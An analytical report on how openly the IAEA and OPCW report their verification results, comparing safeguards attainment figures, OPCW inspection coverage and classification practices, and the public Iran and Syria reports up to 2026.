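The total of 352 evaluated facilities matches the total for 2000 only by coincidence. Adding the other three tables gives 503 evaluated facilities, with objectives met at 455 (90%).

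The result at conversion and fuel plants was weaker than the overall figure of 92%. These plants made up 9% of the evaluated facilities but 8 of the 29 shortfalls. They handle uranium and plutonium in bulk, so inspectors have to measure the material instead of counting sealed items. In 2000, the IAEA had fully attained the quantity part at 34 of 38 such plants. That rate of 89% isn't directly comparable with the 74% in the 2010 report, because the IAEA changed both the standard and the set of states in between. Governments still had good reason to ask what had gone wrong at the eight plants, and they could ask because the 2010 report disclosed how many had fallen short.

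In the 2015 tables the column for objectives met is gone. The numbers of facilities, inspections and inspector days are still there, and the same layout in the leaked report for 2019 makes it possible to follow the states under integrated safeguards over nine years:

| States under integrated safeguards | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 470 | 535 | 553 |
| Facilities evaluated (2010, 2015) or inspected (2019) | 352 | 370 | 385 |
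| Inspections | 1,330 | 1,328 | 1,319 |
| Inspector days | 4,121 | 4,260 | 4,007 |
| Facilities with objectives met | 323 | not given | not given |

The group gained states over this period, so the columns do not cover the same countries. Still, the number of facilities rose by 18% while the number of inspections hardly changed, so the average number of inspections per facility fell from 2.8 in 2010 to 2.4 in 2019. That could reflect an efficient use of better information or a slow loss of coverage. The row the Secretariat removed would help a reader judge which.

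The same problem affects conversion and fuel plants. Inspectors spent 924 days at 29 of them in 2015, up from 877 days at 31 in 2010, which suggests that the IAEA was trying harder there, but the tables don't show whether the 74% improved.

### The move to an approach for each state

Heinonen accepted that the SIR had changed partly because the IAEA's method had changed. Since the late 1980s, inspectors had worked from the Safeguards Criteria, which prescribed how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility in any country. From 2001 the IAEA began replacing these criteria with a state-level approach, which treats a country's nuclear activities as a whole. In 2012 the General Conference asked for an explanation of the new approach, and the Director General gave the Board one in August 2013. Board members then raised so many questions that the Secretariat held six technical meetings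 with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and wrote a second paper, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

The new method starts with the ways a state could get material for a bomb. In one example from the paper, a country has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at a secret facility. The Secretariat sets a technical objective for detecting each of the four steps, ranks the objectives by priority and, where it can, identifies more than one way to meet each of them. Inspectors then follow an annual plan.

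The IAEA argued that this was better than "mechanistically" carrying out a list of activities, because staff could concentrate on the steps that mattered most in a given country. It also saved money. The 53 states then under integrated safeguards held 75% of all nuclear material under safeguards but took up only about half the safeguards budget. The evidence that the method worked better was less precise, and governments could not put a number on its effect on detection. The Secretariat wrote that random inspections had improved coverage at plants that handle material in bulk, and that evaluating all information about a state had exposed undeclared material or activities "in a number of cases".

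The paper records member states asking mostly for clarification in 2013 and 2014. They asked how the method would apply to states whose agreements cover only certain items or facilities, and they wanted a glossary of the new terms. The Secretariat stressed in its answers that the method would create no new obligations and would treat states with the same type of agreement alike, which suggests that many governments worried more about being singled out than about losing performance data. The fifth meeting covered performance measurement, along with how the IAEA draws conclusions and consults states.

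### Whether the change required dropping the figures

The old figure is hard to carry over to the new method. Two of the four steps in the example, the secret workshop and the secret separation plant, would happen at places the IAEA doesn't know about. Nobody can report the share of unknown facilities at which inspectors met their objectives, and the IAEA said it would specify the effort against undeclared activities only "in more general terms". The new method is also flexible, so a single missed visit means less. If inspectors skip one check but cover the same step in another way, an old-style grade could show a failure where there was no gap.

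These points explain why the old figure was no longer enough, but not why it had to be dropped. The figures for 2000 measured checks on declared material at declared facilities, not the search for secret plants, and the IAEA went on doing those checks. In the 2014 paper, the Secretariat called them the "core" of safeguards and said it would continue to express the effort at declared facilities as a probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time, which is very close to the old inspection goal. Heinonen likewise wrote that the internal guidelines for integrated safeguards still required inspectors to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness.

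The 2010 report provides better evidence than either of these statements. According to the IAEA, only countries under integrated safeguards had tailor-made state-level approaches up to 2014. The table shows 323 successes out of 352 for these countries. The Secretariat had therefore already reported, at least to governments, a result for the states where it used the new method.

The IAEA report also left out the 2015 figures for the other states, where the Safeguards Criteria were still in use. Inspectors there were working from the criteria as of August 2014, and the Secretariat planned to keep them as the main basis for work at declared facilities even after each state had its own approach.

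In its 2014 paper, the IAEA told the Board that after each year's work it would check whether the plan met the objectives, whether staff had done everything in the plan, and whether they had done it well enough to attain the objectives to the intended level. It promised that the performance results "will continue to be reported in the annual SIR". The report for 2015 contained none of the figures that Heinonen was looking for. The Secretariat could perhaps say that it kept the letter of the promise, since the SIR still describes difficulties and states a finding for each group of countries, but a reader of the 2014 paper would have expected more.

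Confidentiality is a possible reason for omitting the results, though a weak one. When a table shows seven successes at eight reprocessing plants, an informed reader might guess which plant failed. But the Secretariat could have merged the small categories, and nobody could identify 12 unnamed power reactors out of 163. In any case, the SIR goes to governments, not the public.

A stronger objection is that an attainment figure can mislead when the standard behind it varies. Inspectors who met a target of a 20% chance of detecting a diversion at every facility would have an attainment figure of 100%. If they instead met a 90% target at 80% of facilities and achieved nothing at the rest, their attainment figure would fall to 80%, but they would catch a diversion at a randomly chosen facility 72% of the time. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the target depended on the material and the type of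 inspection, wherever the facility was. State-level approaches are internal documents, and their objectives and priorities differ between countries. If the IAEA brought back the old column, governments would learn less from it than they did in 2000. They would also need to know the targets, at least as totals for each type of material.

### Reviews by insiders and outsiders

The IAEA checks its own work. According to the 2014 paper, a team of specialists writes an evaluation of each state, the team's division reviews it, the division's director clears it, and a departmental committee and subcommittee examine it. A section that assesses the effectiveness of safeguards then carries out a quality review. That section belongs to the office of the Deputy Director General who runs the safeguards department, so the final reviewers work for the head of the department they are reviewing.

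For 2019, the IAEA reported additional peer reviews of 21 annual plans and five of the 183 state evaluations that staff completed that year. Teams from within the department reviewed the five evaluations. The Secretariat did not report what the reviewers found, whether they disagreed with any conclusion, or whether anything changed as a result. The reviews may well improve the work, but governments can't use them to judge it without the findings.

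Outsiders have a smaller role. The 2014 paper mentions periodic audits of safeguards processes by auditors "from outside of the Department", who could still be IAEA employees. It explicitly mentions external auditors only for information security. A process audit can show that staff followed a procedure without showing that the procedure would catch a diversion. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, discussed performance targets for state-level approaches in 2019, but it advises and reports to the Director General.

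The Board also receives information about performance outside the SIR. The Secretariat reports on its programme and budget halfway through each two-year cycle and again at the end, and those reports could include an attainment figure. But governments read the conclusions on each group of states in the SIR, and Heinonen complained that the link between those conclusions and the inspectors' results had weakened.

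### What has come back since 2015

The full report for 2019 did not restore the column, although it mentions technical objectives. The IAEA wrote that inspectors needed "additional effort" to attain these objectives in the five states that had not provided timely access or support. So the Secretariat was tracking whether inspectors attained their objectives, but it did not report how many they had attained, in those five states or elsewhere.

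The IAEA told the General Conference that, by mid-2021, its revised procedure for state-level approaches included performance targets, which define how intensively and how often staff must act to meet each objective. In-house experts had tested and refined the procedure between March and June of that year. With these targets, the Secretariat could calculate an attainment figure under the new method. That makes the lack of a common yardstick a weaker excuse for leaving out results, but the public report of 2025 still gave none.

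In the same report to the General Conference, which covered the year to June 2021, the IAEA acknowledged that pandemic travel restrictions had affected its ability to carry out some planned inspections. It had given priority to urgent work, and cameras and remote data links had helped it track material where inspectors arrived late or not at all. It concluded that safeguards had remained as effective as in previous years. That may be true, since the new method lets staff make up for a missed visit with remote monitoring, among other means, but the Secretariat gave no measure of effectiveness for either period. Under the timeliness rules of 2000, a long run of missed visits would have lowered a facility's grade unless other checks filled the gap, and governments could have seen how many facilities' grades had fallen.

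## The OPCW's Verification Implementation Report and its public summary

The IAEA publishes the opening pages of its restricted report, but the OPCW writes separate reports for different readers, and as many as three of them can cover the same year of inspections.

| Document | Readers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification Implementation Report (VIR) | Governments | Late July or early August of the following year, for the Executive Council's October session |
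| Verification summary | Anyone | Late September, for the 2018 edition |
| Annual report of the OPCW | Anyone | November in recent years, after the Council has considered a draft |

The VIR for 2023 is dated 2 August 2024. The Secretariat corrected it on 3 October, five days before the Executive Council met. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 107th Session of the Executive Council* (2024), the Council "considered and noted" the VIR.

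The annual report covers everything the OPCW does, including training courses and finances. The Council's account of its own work lists the draft annual report and the VIRs as separate items of business (OPCW, 2019). The final annual report goes to the Conference of all 193 members. The OPCW presented its 2024 annual report in late November 2025, four months after the date on the 2024 VIR (OPCW, 2025). The 2019 annual report came later, in April 2021, nearly sixteen months after the year ended (OPCW, 2021).

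The OPCW also produces a yearly report on its own conduct. The *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020) cites a financial regulation that requires the office's director to report on the office's work and on what became of its recommendations. The Director-General sends that report through the Council to the Conference.

### What governments get

Outsiders know little about the VIR's contents, but they do know that it covers how many members have applied the guidelines on mixtures containing low concentrations of certain toxic chemicals. The Conference told the Secretariat to report this in the VIR when it approved the guidelines in 2009. The Secretariat has gathered this information by survey. According to the OPCW's public summary for 2018, only 61 of the 193 members had answered any of the eight surveys since 2011, and 18 of those 61 had not yet applied the guidelines.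 The VIR may well list these states.

The Council's records add little. Iran and Russia made statements on the VIR for 2023, but the Council's report lists only the speakers, so a reader cannot tell whether they disputed a finding. Russia had no seat on the Council and spoke as an observer. That fits the Confidentiality Annex, under which all OPCW members, including those without a Council seat, receive the general reports on verification.

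The entire VIR for 2023 is numbered in the OPCW's highly protected series. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), the VIR for 2024 came in two parts, a main report in the ordinary series and a "Confidential Annex" in the highly protected one. Officials must store and handle a single document according to its most sensitive table. With two parts, a ministry can presumably circulate the main text much more freely, although an ordinary number does not by itself make that text public.

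The Council noted both parts in October 2025, and its report records no statements on them. On the same schedule, the VIR for 2025 was due at the Council's session of 6–9 October 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, an independent catalogue, lists a 14-page report of that session. The annual report for 2025 went to the Conference as usual, and TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists it on the agenda for the week that began on 23 November 2026.

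### Coverage of chemical plants in 2018

The public summary for 2018 contains enough figures for an outsider to try to judge the inspectorate. It mainly covers the chemical industry, which the convention divides into four classes. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons, such as sarin, and a few close relatives. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses but could serve as weapons or ingredients for them. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. The fourth class consists of other plants that make organic chemicals.

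| Class of plant | Open to inspection at the end of 2018 | Inspected | Coverage as published | Inspector days per visit | Visits with issues needing further attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 26 | 11 | 42% | 20 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 208 | 42 | 21% | 23 | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | 357 | 19 | 5% | 10 | 0 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,264 | 169 | 4% | 10 | 3 |

The Secretariat carried out exactly 241 inspections every year from 2014 to 2019, so the total reflects what the member states agreed to pay for. It shows that the Secretariat kept up its programme, but it does not measure the quality of the inspections.

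The coverage rates are more useful because they give the chance that inspectors went to a particular plant. For example, an observer might think there is a 20% chance that one Schedule 1 facility is cheating. If inspectors choose sites at random and, generously, never miss a violation when they visit, a clean year at 42% coverage should lower that 20% to about 13%. For the fourth class, at 4% coverage, a clean year lowers it only to about 19%. These reductions are upper limits on the reassurance one year of inspections can give, because inspectors sometimes miss violations. The summary does not give the chance that a visit would expose one.

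Between 1997, when the convention came into force, and the end of 2018, inspectors visited 1,895 plants of the fourth class. Those plants make up at most 44% of the current list, since some may no longer be open to inspection. If inspectors chose 4% of plants at random each year, about two-thirds would go ten years without a visit. The OPCW sensibly puts more effort where the chemicals are more dangerous, but this coverage would do little to reassure a government worried about a secret weapons programme in an ordinary factory.

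The summary also breaks down inspections by region. Asia had 58% of the inspectable sites and 42% of the inspections, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 5% of the sites and 11% of the inspections. A site in Latin America and the Caribbean was therefore about three times as likely to be inspected as one in Asia. The convention limits how many inspections of ordinary chemical plants each country must accept per year, which probably explains part of the gap. Regional differences in the kinds of plant may also contribute.

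The OPCW's published figures don't always agree. It reported 21% coverage for Schedule 2, but its tables list 189 inspectable sites in one place and 208 in another, which would make the rate 22% or 20%. It also put the number of countries that received industry inspections at 42 in one passage and 43 in another. These mismatches are small and may come from counts made on different dates, but outsiders can't resolve them because the underlying declarations are mostly classified.

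All these figures concern plants that states declared. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state, declared or not, but no state asked for one in 2018 or 2024. The OPCW summary has no equivalent of the IAEA's broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material.

### Inspector days, aims and issues

OPCW inspectors worked 6,792 days in 2018. They spent 55% of this time on chemical weapons, including 1,395 days on Syria, and the rest on industry. The largest item was 1,864 days at three plants in the United States that were destroying old weapons, where inspectors were continuously present. The total will fall when that destruction is finished, so a fall doesn't mean that inspectors are doing worse.

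Inspector days are more informative when divided by the number of inspections. A Schedule 2 inspection took an average of 23 inspector days, against 10 for a plant of the fourth class. Thirteen inspections ended with an "issue requiring further attention", including 9 of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections (21%) and 3 of the 169 at plants of the fourth class (2%). Schedule 2 plants may comply less well, or inspectors may find more there because they look harder, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

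The OPCW did not disclose what the 13 issues were, which countries they concerned or whether anyone had resolved them. It did report that inspectors marked observations at another 180 visits "gather further information", typically because of problems with declarations that fell short of the more serious category. Most inspections therefore found something that needed follow-up. This mostly reflects the quality of states' and companies' paperwork, but it is also mild evidence that the inspectors were paying attention.

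The summary's strongest claim is that the Secretariat met "the mandated inspection aims" at every inspection. For Schedule 2 plants, the convention lists particular aims, which are to verify that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that quantities match the declaration, and that no Schedule 2 chemicals have gone to a banned use. The summary does not explain how inspectors decide that they have met these aims. They took samples for analysis at seven of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections, so at the other 35 they must have relied on other means, such as checking records and equipment.

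The perfect score is also hard to interpret because five inspections in 2018 were at plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection, usually a sign that a declaration was out of date or wrong. If those five count among the inspections that met their aims, an inspection can meet its aims at a plant that was not subject to it. If they do not, the score covers fewer inspections than the wording suggests. One member, Tonga, had not sent even its initial declaration, due in 2003, and the Secretariat acknowledged that it could not carry out its verification tasks there. This doesn't affect the score either, because only inspections that took place are counted.

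The IAEA's old figures for goal attainment were more useful than a measure that always comes out at 100%, because they included shortfalls that readers could compare.

The OPCW was much more informative about the outside laboratories that analyse its samples, which it tests regularly. One institution prepares the test samples, the participants analyse them, another institution evaluates the results, and the OPCW grades them. In one 2018 test, nine laboratories got an A, three a B, three a C and one an F. In another, two of the nine participants got an F. The summary includes these grades without naming the laboratories that received them. It also lists every approved laboratory, with an asterisk beside a South Korean defence institute that the OPCW had suspended after a poor result.

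A laboratory test can measure whether a laboratory correctly identifies what is in a sample because the organisers already know the answer. The published inspection figures do not measure whether inspectors would detect a violation. To measure this, the Secretariat would have to stage a mock violation at a cooperating plant and see whether an inspection team noticed it. The OPCW ran no field exercise for a challenge inspection in 2018, although it started preparing one and a small team of inspectors took part in a Canadian exercise.

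### The unnamed possessor

The OPCW still withholds the name of one country that declared chemical weapons, although press reports and arms control researchers have long identified it as South Korea. At the state's request, both the summary for 2018 and the annual report for 2024 list it only as "A State Party". The 2024 report does so even though inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stocks by July 2023.

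A reader of the summary can infer that the unnamed state had destroyed its declared weapons by the end of 2018, because the United States was then the only country with any left to destroy. But the OPCW gave no finishing date or tonnage for the unnamed state, so the reader cannot check whether it met its deadline. Other member governments can learn the state's name and check, because the convention entitles them to see each other's declarations. If the state is South Korea, the neighbour with the most direct interest is North Korea, which has not joined the convention and has no right to see the declarations.

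The published tonnage also gives individual states' figures less protection than it would if there were hundreds of contributors, because only seven states possessed declared stockpiles. The OPCW published their combined total of 72,304.290 tonnes, so anyone who learned six of the figures could subtract them to get the seventh. The U.S. figure can be calculated from the summary, which says inspectors had verified the destruction of 25,402 tonnes, or 91.47% of the country's main stock. That implies a main stock of about 27,770 tonnes.

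There is a reasonable case for the OPCW not printing the name. A state that hands over sensitive information needs to know that the inspectorate will keep its promise of confidentiality even after a newspaper has guessed the answer. If a leak or a good guess ended the obligation, anyone who wanted to expose a state could do it by leaking. The weakness of this argument is that it applies equally well to any secret, however pointless. It's a reason for the Secretariat to keep quiet until the state agrees, but not for the state to go on refusing.

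### The annual report for 2024 compared with the summary for 2018

The note at the front of the summary for 2018 describes it as part of a yearly series and contains no mention of the series ending. It is unclear whether the series continued. The annual report contains much of the same information, so comparing the two shows what a reader would lose without a separate summary.

| Item | Summary for 2018 | Annual report for 2024 |
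|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections | 241 | 200 |
| Schedule 1 sites inspected | 11 (42%) | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 sites inspected | 42 (21%) | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 sites inspected | 19 (5%) | 10 (3%) |
| Other chemical plants inspected | 169 (4%) | 137 (3%) |
| Inspector days, all work | 6,792 | 3,530 |
| Inspector days, industry | 3,053 | 2,223 |
| Inspection aims | Met at every inspection | No statement beside the results |
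| "Uncertainties" | Not reported | None |
| Visits with issues needing further attention | 13 | 11 |
| Visits with further information needed | 180 | 108 |
| Visits to plants not subject to inspection | 5 | 3 |
| Inspections with sampling | 9 | 6 |
| Trade records that did not match | 546 of 829 | 567 of 807 |
| Industry inspections by region | Given | Not given beside the results |

The annual report contains most of the core figures, and some of them are easier to use there. Its ten-year series show that inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, then rose to 160 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. Inspections with sampling did not recover, with one in 2020, none in 2021 or 2022, and one in 2023. A reader who saw only the 2023 inspection total would think the inspectorate was nearly back to normal.

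The cut from 241 inspections to 200 fell entirely on the two lowest-risk classes, which lost 9 and 32 inspections. Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspections stayed at the same number, although coverage fell slightly because there were more sites. Member states chose the cut by setting a target of 200 in the 2024 budget, so the Secretariat delivered its programme in full in both years. Some governments want to return to 241, and the UK government supported this in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), published in March.

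Visits also became shorter. The average industry inspection took 12.7 inspector days in 2018 and 11.1 in 2024, and the average for Schedule 2 plants fell from 23 to 18. The OPCW reported that it had improved its electronic inspection tool and revised its report templates, which would save time without making inspections less thorough. The share of visits that produced an issue for further attention was almost the same, at 5.4% in 2018 and 5.5% in 2024. This is some evidence that inspectors were finding as much in less time, but the comparison is weak because there were only 11 such cases in one year and 13 in the other.

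Most of the fall in total inspector days has an innocent explanation. Inspector days at weapons destruction plants dropped from 1,864 to 163 once the American stocks had been destroyed, and this alone accounts for about half of the fall.

When one member exports a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to another, both declare the amount, and the Secretariat compares the two. The amounts didn't match for 66% of the larger transfers in the declarations covered by the summary for 2018, and for 70% in those covered by the annual report for 2024. Ordinary causes include shipments that cross the end of the year and different code numbers for the same chemical. Still, when about two-thirds of transfers show a mismatch, it is hard to pick out one that reflects a real problem. The mismatch rate is one of the most useful public indicators of how well the system works, and the OPCW published it for both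 years.

Beside the 2024 results, a statement that inspectors recorded no uncertainties replaces the claim about inspection aims. An uncertainty is apparently more serious than an issue needing further attention. This measure is slightly better because it concerns what inspectors found, but it isn't defined either.

The annual report also names fewer states than it did in 2018. That year the OPCW named Tonga as the state with no initial declaration, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Pakistan, Russia and Viet Nam as countries that had not agreed to let inspectors combine two visits in one trip. In 2024 it mentioned that one state still owed an initial declaration but did not name it in that passage, and the paragraph on combined trips names no country that refuses them. The OPCW named uncooperative states publicly in 2018, which the IAEA does not do even in its restricted report on the states that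 kept inspectors out of parts of their facilities.

### Disputes over openness

In 2018, the Secretariat asked governments to choose classification levels carefully and keep the number of classified documents to a minimum. States had sent it 810 documents that year, and 57% of them were classified, up from 50% in 2017. By pages, the classified share was 77%.

States have a fair answer to this complaint. Four-fifths of the classified pages were at the middle level, "protected", in documents that averaged 31 pages each. These were probably mostly declarations about chemical plants, where the case for protecting trade secrets is strongest. The complaint also covers only what states submit. The Director-General classifies what the Secretariat writes, including the VIR, so governments' habits do not explain why the Secretariat's assessment of a year's inspections should be secret. The two-part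 VIR for 2024 suggests that much of that assessment did not need to be secret.

Civil society groups are concerned instead with whether outsiders get a hearing. In a magazine published by IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, Aayushi Sharma proposed strengthening the convention through better participation by civil society. The OPCW's annual report describes its outreach to civil society, including at the yearly Conference, but attending the Conference does not give outsiders the evidence. A researcher who attends without having read the VIR can question the 200 inspections but not the standard by which inspectors judged them.

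Governments' views on openness depend on the subject. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, praised the "transparent approach" of the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior. The praise was for how she had communicated developments in Syria, not for the routine verification of industry.

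A state can also publish its own verification information. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* has chapters on Britain's declarations under the convention and on the inspections it received. The convention restricts what the OPCW may release about a country without its consent, but it doesn't stop the country from releasing information about itself. If every member with a chemical industry published a similar report, outsiders could learn much of what the OPCW cannot tell them. But each government would be reporting on itself, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to publish.

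## Public reports on single countries: Iran and Syria

The IAEA's Secretariat did not name the three states that kept inspectors out of parts of their facilities in 2019, even to governments. Reports on Iran and Syria, by contrast, become public soon after governments receive them, and they contain dates, quantities and the names of facilities. The IAEA reports on Iran before every quarterly meeting of its Board of Governors, and the OPCW has reported on Syria every month since late 2013.

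| | Most states (IAEA) | Iran (IAEA) | Syria (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | Before each quarterly Board meeting | Monthly |
| First readers | Member states | The Board and the UN Security Council | The Executive Council and the UN Security Council |
| Route to the public | The Board releases the opening parts | The Board releases the whole report | The UN issues the report as an ordinary document |
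| Typical public detail | The state's place in a group with the same conclusion | Every declared facility by name, stock estimates, letters between the two sides | Visits, samples, interviews and open questions |

The difference arose because governments in the policy-making organs decided, in both cases, that a country was breaking its obligations, or probably was, and ordered the Secretariat to keep reporting on it.

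### How an Iran report becomes public

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, addresses each report to the Board and, at the same time, to the Security Council. The report dated 4 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), is ten pages long and marked "For official use only". Governments also get a technical briefing. In its September 2026 statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the EU thanked the head of the safeguards department for one.

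Journalists usually see the report before the Board discusses it. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) draws on a confidential copy of the February edition, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) came out the same day as the November edition. Grossi then presents the main findings when he opens the Board's meeting. In his 8 June statement, which the IAEA (2026) published, he said the agency had lost track of the material at Iran's bombed facilities, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

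Finally, the Board derestricts the report, making the whole document public, and the Secretariat stamps the date on it. The Board derestricted the June report on 10 June, six days after the date on the cover. It also derestricted the report for its November meeting (IAEA, 2025) on 20 November and the February report (IAEA, 2026) on 4 March.

The restriction therefore lasts about a week and protects very little, but during that week the public depends on the passages journalists choose to quote. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), an article on a Lebanese news site, warned readers in November 2026 that the full text was not yet available and that they should keep the quoted extracts separate from September's public findings. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) presents a Persian text of the November report as an exclusive and accurately warns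 that the IAEA's inability to verify does not prove that Iran diverted anything.

Publication is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5 of the model safeguards agreement, which requires the consent of the states concerned. The June report breaks down Iran's uranium by level of enrichment. Iran's ambassador did not invoke the rule when he addressed the Board before its vote that month. Najafi (2026) himself quoted figures from a restricted document, the Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) for 2024, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*.

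### The thinner reports of 2016

The detail in an Iran report depends on what the Board and the Security Council have asked for and on how the Director General interprets the request. Until the end of 2015, the quarterly reports gave Iran's stock of uranium at each enrichment level in kilograms. In January 2016 the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect, and the Security Council resolutions that had called for the old reports lapsed.

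The first report under the deal, dated 26 February 2016, was much shorter. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, wrote that the enriched uranium stock had not exceeded the deal's limit of 300 kg, but he did not give its size. He did give a figure for heavy water, 130.9 tonnes, slightly over the limit of 130.

Western governments asked for more detail, as did outside analysts such as David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. A reader who knows only that a stock is below 300 kg has to trust the IAEA on compliance and can't see whether the stock is growing. Amano answered in March that the basis for reporting had changed, because the old resolutions were no longer in force and his task was now to verify the deal. He said he would include the information he considered necessary.

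Amano was right that the old reporting requests had lapsed, but he could still have included the number. A year later, under the same deal and Security Council resolution, the IAEA published a figure of 101.7 kg.

By September 2025 the IAEA was sending the Board two Iran reports a quarter. That month, one covered the nuclear deal (IAEA, 2025) and the other covered the ordinary safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025), and the Board derestricted both on 11 September. The Board's November resolution, GOV/2025/71, states that the old Security Council resolutions came back into force on 28 September and lists them (IAEA, 2025). This time the Board left less to the Director General's judgement. It required each report to give the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and its inventories of centrifuges and related equipment.

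By June 2026 the IAEA had hardly any of the information on that list, but it still had to address each item, so for nearly every one it said explicitly in its report that it did not know. Under the 2016 approach, a Director General might have written only a few general sentences in the same situation.

### The 2026 reports and votes

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of that month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted resolution GOV/2025/71. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

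In the SIR for 2025, the first of the year's two main verdicts, Grossi drew no conclusion about the previously declared material that inspectors could not verify. The Board repeated this in the preamble to its resolution of 10 June. The published resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), has the same title as the June report.

The report of 4 June gave the details behind that one sentence. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Between the February report and this one, inspectors entered only the Bushehr power plant, on 1–3 June. The IAEA assessed that the attacks of June 2025 had affected seven facilities that held nuclear material and one reactor under construction. Iran said the attacks also hit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The other 13 facilities, including three units at Bushehr, were undamaged.

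The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. By an IAEA yardstick that Reuters cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not provide any information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts in June 2026, or say whether Iran was still enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it had.

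The Board adopted its resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Venezuela, the 35th member, was not allowed to take part, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). In the resolution, the Board told Iran to hand over complete information on its nuclear material and give inspectors the access they needed to check it. The Board also repeated that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted. Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, that finding is enough for the Board to act.

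In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, but it did not report Iran to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a September joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, argued that the IAEA's statute makes such a report mandatory. The four countries, which sponsored the referral, said the Board had put off the report in June 2025 and at four meetings since, and that patience had brought no improvement. Iran had allowed no inspections anywhere since June. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years.

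The referral itself imposes no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto new ones. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) also notes that the resolution continued the quarterly reports. The Security Council was already receiving them, so the vote changed the dispute's legal standing more than the information the Council receives.

Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September. The next report, of 13 November, described the lack of access as a "serious" matter of proliferation concern, according to passages quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). June's report had called it "a matter of proliferation concern". Grossi also suggested gradual technical steps that could lead to the inspectors' return. Six days after the report, at the Board, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling", according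 to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). By then Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

### Iran's objections and the answers to them

Iran often answers these reports in an explanatory note, which the Secretariat circulates at Iran's request. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces the note that Iran sent on 3 June 2025, three days after the report it disputes. The note is marked for general distribution, so it has none of the restrictions that initially apply to the report.

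Iran's note of June 2024, printed by its state news agency in IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), contains unusually specific complaints about the reporting. One concerns a mismatch in the amount of uranium in waste that a Tehran laboratory had sent to a conversion plant in Isfahan. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024. Iran says that one IAEA report of 26 February described the discrepancy as "resolved" and another that day as "rectified", and that the Secretariat re-issued the reports on 2 March without the usual notice of correction.

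The two words differ in substance, because a state can rectify its books while the question of how the error arose stays open. In May 2024 the IAEA did ask Iran to re-evaluate the old uranium metal experiments that had produced the waste. That may explain the edit, but it would not excuse making it without notice. A government that kept the first version could check Iran's claim, but a member of the public probably could not, because the Board releases a report only when it meets, and by then the new version had replaced the old one. In June 2026 the Secretariat did issue a formal correction, which appears as "Corr.1" in the title of the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026).

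Iran also objected that the Secretariat had told the Board about its letter to Iran of 22 May 2024 before Iran had time to reply. The procedural point is fair, but a rule that the IAEA must wait for an answer would let a state keep any question out of the reports by staying silent. Printing the date of the letter, as the Secretariat did for its correspondence in the June 2026 report, largely solves the problem. The IAEA also reported that Iran had barred several inspectors, and Iran felt that the report did not faithfully reflect that it had accepted 14 new ones and said that 120 were available.

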